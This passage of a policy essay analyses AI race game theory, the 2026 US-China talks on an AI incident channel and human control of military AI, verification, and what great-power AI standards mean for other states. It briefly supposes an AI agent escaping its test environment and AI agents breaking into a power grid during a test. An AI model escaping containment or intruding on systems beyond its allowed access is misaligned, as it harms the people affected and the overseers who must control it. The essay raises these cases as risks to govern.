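| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

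A longer lead makes the race safer, which supports Amodei's argument that democracies should protect their lead so that they can slow down. But the way a state protects its lead can also increase enmity. If chip controls raised the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 60% to 50% despite the longer lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can information about capabilities. Two teams that know they are equally capable keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut so many. Governments might therefore do better to tell each other about accidents than about progress, though a report that an AI agent escaped from its test environment also reveals something about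 what the agent can do.

The model is deliberately extreme in assuming that one team wins everything, a single disaster ruins everybody, and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers have had smaller accidents, such as the Medicare breach, and can learn from them before a larger one happens. Some precautions also make products better. The model is less useful for estimating how dangerous the present race is than for showing which changes make a race safer.

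### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

If a great power discovers a way to make AI safer, its rival may use the discovery to develop AI faster, just as drivers may speed up when they have better brakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies races in which states can gain speed by accepting a greater risk of disaster. It finds that safety improvements don't always reduce the total danger, because competitors may respond by taking more risk.

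A simple game shows when this happens. Two evenly matched states each choose to be careful or to rush. If only one rushes, it wins. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to a state, and a safe victory by the other is worth 20. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a winner that rushed may cause one, in which case each state loses 100. The table shows a state's average payoff.

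| Chance that a rushed system causes a disaster | One state rushes alone | Both are careful | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| 15% | 70 | 60 | 36 |
| 5% | 90 | 60 | 52 |

When rushing carries a 30% risk, a state that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. If a new safety method halves that risk to 15%, rushing alone is worth 70 instead of 40, so neither state can rely on the other's restraint and both rush. The method has then raised the actual chance of a disaster from zero to 15%, and both states are worse off. A further improvement, from 15% to 5%, does make the world safer, because the states are already rushing.

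Better safety is therefore most likely to backfire when a technology that was too dangerous to rush becomes merely risky. In this game the turning point is a 20% risk, and it is lower when the states are less hostile to each other. If each state valued the other's victory at 80, neither would break a mutual restraint until the risk fell below 5%.

The first row also has a bad outcome. If one state expects the other to rush, it prefers to rush too, because being careful would give it −16 instead of 12. Whether the two are careful therefore depends on what each expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2025) argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, the beliefs that make winning seem so important also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, so a state that took them seriously should prefer mutual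 restraint. Their argument makes a deal look more achievable than Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model does, but it depends on both governments believing that the danger is great.

Evidence of danger can encourage restraint in a way that a safety method may not. If officials think rushing carries a 15% risk, a convincing test showing that the risk is 30% would make restraint possible. A state should therefore be more willing to share such a result with its rival than it would be if it considered only the risk of leaking secrets. Before sharing a new safety method, it should also consider whether the method would make the rival more careful or only more confident.

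### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration restarted talks as part of its trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks excluded American controls on chip exports.

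China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the meeting. Roytburg pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

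Later that week Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI. The White House described it similarly but called the technology "super intelligence", a phrase it said both leaders had accepted, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

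The two governments left open what counts as an incident, which matters more than the choice of words. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. He also asked who would answer at each end of the line.

A communication channel between the two governments would be most useful when one might mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and have no quick way to learn that nobody had ordered it. An early message could stop them from retaliating. Both governments would want to exchange such messages, so the channel resembles a coordination good, which rivals can supply without trusting each other much. But the government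 receiving a message would still have to believe it, and a government that had ordered an attack would also have a reason to call it an accident.

The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents to their governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its leading developers report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A hotline between governments could not have sped up OpenAI's late warning about the Medicare breach unless the company had told Washington first.

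Experts disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A low threshold would reveal more about how agents fail, but also more about each country's companies. Raising it would make it easier to accept, but might have excluded a breach as minor as the Medicare one.

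### What each side wanted from the next round

The two governments described their aims for November differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and he made clear that the countries would keep competing.

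Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three topics for the November AI dialogue between China and the US. Officials should agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They should decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if one side fails to report. They should also bring more countries into the discussion. The commentary draws on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations, but it is not an official agenda.

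The demand for consequences goes further than anything in the September statements. If China formally supported this demand, the channel could become a rule with consequences for governments that break it. The wish to include more countries could be harder to reconcile with American policy. Trump told reporters in November that he and Xi would make "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He seems to want a k-group of two, while China has often said it prefers the United Nations.

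Neither list includes binding duties on developers. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the talks much closer to a safety standard, and to the costs that companies want to avoid.

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced the joint guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would require or when officials would negotiate them. Still, the announcement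 was a departure for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a much narrower understanding in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

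The understanding is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations the understanding covers or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision, but that involvement may not make an accidental war less likely.

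The separate round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place and, if so, what it settled. The leaders' statements in Shenzhen don't resolve the questions officials had left for that meeting, such as what counts as an incident and how soon one must be reported.

### Verification and the fear of containment

The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has raised the serious objection that a deal with China would be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a company skipped a safety test or kept a second copy of a dangerous model. A lack of accidents also proves little, since a careless developer may have been lucky.

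A deal needs more verification if the states expect one of them to win the race soon. In the example of precautions, suppose that cheating is secret and the other state has some chance each year of discovering it. If both states discount the future by 5% a year and expect the race to continue indefinitely, an 11% yearly chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. If they also see a 20% yearly chance that one of them will win for good, the chance of discovery must be 63%. If they see a 40% yearly chance of such a win, even certain discovery after a year would not be enough. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest if American and Chinese leaders think that the race is nearly over. It is weaker for measures that neither side has much reason to cheat on, such as an incident channel.

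Chinese officials worry instead that talk of safety helps the United States hold their country back. American policy has given them some grounds for this worry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. On 4 December the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised the use of export controls to create a "technological iron curtain", as Gulf News reported in *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

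Excluding chip controls made the September talks easier to start, but it did not address this worry. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that any weakness China admitted in safety talks would help justify new controls.

Liu Chong, a Chinese analyst, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing technology. This would partly avoid both problems, because nobody has to verify a definition, and a common scale for grading accidents would reveal little about how to build a model. Shared terms might also bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together by letting them compare evidence. If one government thought that rushing carried a 5% risk and the other thought 30%, the first would rush whatever the second did. But governments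 can agree on what a severe risk is and still disagree about who should slow down to avoid it.

### Neither joint supply nor a contest over one standard

Joint supply in Snidal's sense would require each government to accept a burden because the other was accepting one too. The two governments haven't done this yet. The incident channel will need some staff and will sometimes be embarrassing, but it doesn't oblige any company to delay a model. Both armies may have wanted to keep humans involved in military decisions anyway, since few generals would like to hand their authority to a machine.

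Outside the talks, each country still writes its own rules. China's include political content, while those of the United States favor American technology. These could still become rival standards, each with its own followers. On incidents and human control, however, the governments broadly agree on the aim and have no detailed texts to dispute. For now, the dialogue is mostly a way to build confidence. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

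The evidence on the sixth premise is therefore mixed. China has reacted more clearly to American chip controls than to American safety rules. Gulf News reports that the latest controls have slowed the development of some Chinese models, while Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The slowdown protects the American lead for a time, but if China no longer wants American chips, it will have less reason to accept safety conditions in return for them. It is much harder to see from outside whether Chinese developers have cut back on testing to catch up.

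China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack computers and were trained on sensitive data. Such a rule could protect people abroad from misuse without any agreement with Washington, and it would also keep valuable tools out of foreign hands. It might be a better example of a country supplying safety out of self-interest than anything in the joint statements, particularly if it covered open-weight models and Chinese companies lost foreign users as a result.

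A first warning through the incident channel would be stronger evidence that the two countries can supply safety jointly than another summit would be, especially if it concerned a failure that the other side would not otherwise have discovered. There may not be much time for this to happen, because officials are preparing the AI dialogue within the trade consultation mechanism, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt the safety talks even if neither government had changed its mind about AI.

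## What the arrangement means for other states

If American and Chinese officials agree on what counts as an AI incident, about 190 other countries will have to accept their definition. It may make people in those countries safer, but they may also have one or more separate complaints: the definition may leave out the failures they worry about most, it may make AI more expensive for their companies, or they may see it only after the decisions are final.

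Climate policy has attracted similar complaints. Blomquist and colleagues describe a postcolonial critique that international rules that look neutral can give powerful states economic control over others and spread their values. On this view, the phrase "global public good" helps justify demanding the same effort from every country, even when a few countries caused the problem. They quote an estimate that the rich countries of the Global North have used more than three times their fair share of the atmosphere's capacity for emissions, while the poorest tenth of humanity has produced less than 1% of the carbon dioxide.

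A few countries also create most of the danger from AI, so a rule requiring Kenya and the United States to spend equally on AI safety would be just as unfair. This problem doesn't arise when a great power acts out of self-interest and covers the cost of safety on its own. The criticism applies more when that power makes other states follow its standard.

### Risks that the standards leave out

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) argues that very capable AI would do the most harm in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour. It gives Myanmar as an example of how quickly technology can change such a country. The share of people there with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and some people used the new platforms to spread hate speech that worsened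 ethnic violence.

They discuss six risks: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, the weakening of local cultures, and AI systems that don't act on human values. Economic and cultural decline are serious, but they aren't accidents, misuse or loss of control, so a safety standard can reasonably leave them to other policies. The other four belong to AI safety.

The American testing centre, CAISI, covers some of the dangers that other states face. A test that keeps a model from helping to start a pandemic protects people in Lagos as well as in Chicago. But the centre's instructions don't mention militias that use AI to choose targets, or governments that use it to track opponents. In some countries these dangers are more urgent than a biological attack, and they are less likely to reach American voters.

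Repression would be hard to cover even with a better list of tests. Most proposals rely on national governments to enforce the standard at home, but in this case the government itself would be misusing the system. A provider could forbid its own companies to sell surveillance tools to such governments, but the companies would lose sales and the provider might lose allies.

The complaint is weakest for loss of control. Abungu and colleagues warn that it could kill many people and perhaps cause human extinction, a worry many American and Chinese scientists share. A great power that prevented it out of self-interest would remove one of the six risks for everyone.

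### The cost to countries that buy AI

Few developing countries have a company that could train a model large enough to fall under the EU AI Act's strictest duties, so these duties barely affect their developers. They are more likely to affect businesses in these countries, because the models those businesses use may arrive later, cost more or no longer be free to download.

Suppose the great powers stop their companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models, and this lowers the yearly chance of a $2 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The world gains $2 billion a year on average. A developing country with 0.2% of the world's output would bear about 0.2% of the loss, so it gains $4 million a year. But its companies now pay $15 million a year for access to models they used to run for free, so the country is $11 million a year worse off.

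The result depends on how one counts the harm. If the same country has 1% of the world's people, and the accident would harm people everywhere equally, its share of the benefit is $20 million, so the rule is worth the cost. Measuring losses in money makes poor countries seem to have little at stake, because their people earn less.

Even by the less favourable count, fully compensating the country would cost the providers $11 million, a tiny part of the world's gain. Rich countries similarly helped poorer ones to replace CFCs. Under a related principle in the UN's climate convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities", countries share a problem but don't owe the same effort. Blomquist and colleagues point out that without such help, developing countries may see safety rules as a barrier to growth, as some saw limits on emissions.

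Blomquist and colleagues doubt that developing countries can accept the promise that safe AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that these costs won't matter. A country with no part in developing AI or writing the rules may miss the early benefits and have no way to claim the later ones. American limits on technology transfer in January 2025 had already raised the prospect of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

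Slower progress can also help some developing countries. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to threaten the information technology and telemarketing jobs that rich countries have moved abroad, because companies may automate the work and bring it home. A country that depends on these jobs might welcome an extra year to prepare, even if its hospitals had to wait longer for better AI models.

### When having no say matters

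States traditionally make international law by consent, so a treaty binds only the governments that accept it. A great power can write a standard without any other state's consent. Whether that makes the standard illegitimate depends partly on what legitimacy means. Bodansky (2007), in *The Concept of Legitimacy in International Law*, distinguishes normative legitimacy (whether an institution deserves its authority) from sociological legitimacy (whether people accept that authority). He recommends asking how much authority an institution exercises, what kind, and over which issues.

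The table applies these questions to three measures.

| Measure | What it requires of other countries | How strong the complaint is |
|---|---|---|
| American tests of American models | Nothing | Weak |
| EU AI Act | Their companies must comply to sell in Europe | Moderate |
| Certificates for AI regulators, backed by trade bans | They must pass and enforce particular laws or lose trade | Strong |

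Brazil has little reason to demand a vote on how OpenAI tests its models in California, though it might want to see the results. It has much more reason to demand one if its exports depend on complying with a law that foreigners wrote.

Some legal scholars expected problems like climate change to weaken the rule of consent and lead to more majority voting in international institutions, because a few governments can block a solution that almost everyone needs. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, tested this in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. International law mostly kept its requirement of consent, but states increasingly acted outside it, through informal arrangements or alone. Krisch writes that consent matters less in these cases and hierarchy is "often pronounced".

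A state that can already enforce its law abroad has less to gain from a treaty. Competition law is an example. In 1945 an American court held that American law applied to agreements that foreign companies made abroad if the agreements were meant to affect American imports and did. The European Union later applied its own rules to foreign companies, while talks on a global agreement failed. A small country whose customers suffer from a foreign cartel may be unable to enforce its law this way.

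AI standards seem to be developing in the same way. Nigeria and Indonesia have no vote on the White House accord, the EU AI Act, or the guardrails that Trump plans with Xi.

But a treaty might not give them much influence either. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, write that weaker states' consent is often a formality that legitimates submission to power. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared it to the consent people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system. Another reply to Krisch, *From Contract to Status*, argues that power also mattered during the long period when treaties between formally equal states dominated international law, but the form of the law hid it.

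Even a provider that doesn't care about fairness has a reason to want other states to accept its standard. Governments that see the standard as somebody else's project may do as little as they can, like the low-benefit players in Reuben and Riedl's experiment.

### The case for acting without consent

Defenders of self-interested supply can reply that other states get protection without paying for it. In the earlier example of concentrated development, the leading country lowers the world's yearly chance of a major accident from 9.6% to 3.9% by removing its own risk. For a country that would bear 1% of a $2 trillion loss, this reduces expected losses by about $1.1 billion a year, and the country keeps full control of its own laws. It would be strange to say that the leader should have left its models dangerous until every country agreed.

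If governments took five years to reach a universal agreement and did nothing in the meantime, the chance of at least one major accident in that period would be about 40%, compared with about 18% if the leader acted immediately. The extra accidents would harm the countries that wanted a say as well as the one that was ready to act. Requiring unanimous consent would also give every government a veto, including any that hopes to sell its approval or wants no rules at all.

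This is a strong argument for letting a state make its own companies careful, but a weaker one for forcing a standard on other states, because a gain to the world then no longer ensures a gain to each country. Krisch has some sympathy for arguments that put results before consent, but finds them one-sided because they leave out who should decide. He also discusses the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who at first thought that good results could justify only decisions that benefit some people and harm nobody, but later relaxed this limit.

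The leader's tests of its own models easily meet Scharpf's original standard. The trade threat that pushed the fifth jurisdiction to adopt the safety method does not, because it left that jurisdiction about $1 billion a year worse off. The other countries gained far more than that when it adopted the method, so they could fix this by compensating it.

The kind of public good also matters, because different kinds raise different problems of governance. *What's in a Concept?* (Bodansky, 2012) examines what the idea of global public goods adds to the study of international law. A best-shot good, such as a published alignment method, needs nobody's consent because nobody has to use it. A weakest-link good, such as screening DNA orders, requires every country with a supplier to take part. A great power can threaten these countries, but it will find it hard to supervise thousands of orders if local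 officials think the rule is unfair.

A state has options between unanimous consent and unilateral action that would not delay the most urgent protection. It could adopt a rule at once and let other states help revise it two years later, or publish a draft and answer objections from the countries that would have to follow it. It could also apply the rule to its own companies immediately and wait for an agreement before restricting trade.

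### What other states can do

The easiest response for a small country is to adopt a great power's standard. It then doesn't have to write its own, and its companies need to follow only one set of rules when they export. But a law designed for California or Paris may regulate things that barely exist elsewhere. A country with no frontier developer gets little from copying the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It might get more from a rule about testing foreign chatbots before public hospitals use them.

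A government that doesn't want the standard can pass the required law and hire nobody to enforce it, which is how Drezner's sham standards survive. It saves the cost of enforcement for as long as foreign inspectors don't notice. For a safety rule, this may be worse than open refusal, because other countries will rely on precautions that nobody is taking. Some governments would like to comply but can't afford the staff, so giving them money and training might achieve more than punishing them.

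Larger countries can use the rivalry between the great powers to get better terms from each. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes the sharing of AI's benefits as increasingly part of the rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. It suggests that India could bargain on behalf of a wider group, since India is the largest market open to foreign technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest. India might ask for access to the best models and help building its own.

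India could use the same leverage to demand safety, such as tests in Hindi and Tamil before a model goes on sale. But competition between suppliers can also weaken safety conditions, and most countries don't have India's bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij are cautious about what promises of sharing achieve. For example, poorer countries have given researchers access to genetic resources for work on pandemic products and usually received little of the benefit.

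Small countries can gain more influence by pooling their resources. Suppose a laboratory to test medical chatbots in regional languages would cost $30 million a year and be worth $3 million a year to each of 20 countries. No country would fund it alone. If 11 of them split the cost, each would pay about $2.7 million and still benefit, even if the other nine contributed nothing. In Snidal's terms, any 11 of these countries form a k-group. The laboratory would also give them their own evidence when an American or Chinese company claimed that a model was safe.

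Blomquist and colleagues think regional cooperation could build on existing institutions. They also suggest that countries with advanced AI but no part in a great-power rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs". Such a country could share a method without worrying that it was helping an enemy catch up. However, the most advanced countries are currently rivals.

### The institutes' network and the United Nations

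The International Network of AI Safety Institutes already pools some capacity. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as the other founding members. China was not among them, and Kenya was the only African country. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

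The network's members compare methods and run tests together, but the network can't make a company hold back a model or a government pass a law. In an exercise published in 2025, members tested safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that they tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An American institute working alone would have had less reason to look for this weakness. The exercise suggests that even one member from a poorer region can help change which failures the richer members study, though nobody is obliged to fix the failures they find.

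The United Nations offers much wider membership. The steps listed by the World Internet Conference include a 2025 General Assembly resolution that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They review the evidence and report every year but are not supposed to prescribe policy, and their work excludes military AI. All UN members can take part in the dialogue, and the resolution scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

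Neither body can impose a standard, so other states can use them to raise objections but not to block a standard. The panel could still help a government that can't afford its own evaluators. That government would have a risk assessment that neither the US nor China had written, and could use it to ask a great power why its standard didn't cover a danger. But a yearly report may be out of date by the time diplomats discuss it, and the panel's 40 experts can't examine a company's unreleased models without permission.

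American policy towards the UN process has changed sharply. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and a few months later supported a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel's members, but the General Assembly approved the appointments by a large majority.

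The American objection would be stronger against a body that could license or ban models than it is against a panel that only writes reports. The Trump administration may fear that the panel's definitions will later become part of binding rules, as technical standards often do. But if the United States stays outside the process, it will have less influence over those definitions.

### China's case for inclusive governance

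China supports the UN process and has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested the city as the headquarters. When the World Internet Conference published its report that November, the organisation was still a proposal without established powers. How much say it gives smaller states will depend on whether each member has a vote, which decisions members can vote on and who pays the staff.

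The World Internet Conference report makes a serious case that all countries, whatever their stage of development and priorities, should have equal opportunities to develop and use AI and a place in the bodies that govern it. This answers the complaints about cost and having too little say more directly than anything in the American export programme. The drafting of the report was less inclusive. Its contributors included people from Brazil and Sri Lanka and an Arab technology organisation, but everyone in the writing group worked for an institution based in Beijing.

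China also has a commercial reason to want more countries to take part. In a body with one vote per country, states that want cheap AI would far outnumber those that build frontier models, and many of them could use Chinese open-weight models for free. A company that builds on one of these models trains its engineers to use it, which makes switching later more expensive. These governments may therefore oppose limits on open weights for their own reasons, and China would benefit without pressing them.

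An important question is whether China would keep its commitment to inclusion if doing so hurt its own companies. The same question helped distinguish safety from advantage in American standards. Suppose most members of the new organisation voted to require independent tests before any company published the weights of a very capable model. This would protect people in countries that can't control what their citizens download, but it would heavily burden Chinese developers. Chinese officials could then cite the principle of national sovereignty in their own AI safety framework as a reason to ignore the vote. The United States would face a similar choice if a majority asked for foreign evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. It has been more open about its position than China, and rejects any such control by international bodies.

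The two countries also differ in how they offer access to AI. The American export programme favours buyers that might otherwise choose Chinese technology. Chinese open-weight models are available to almost anyone, so access depends on neither political alignment nor safety. A small state benefits from downloading a model because no foreign government can switch it off during a dispute, but this also means that nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.
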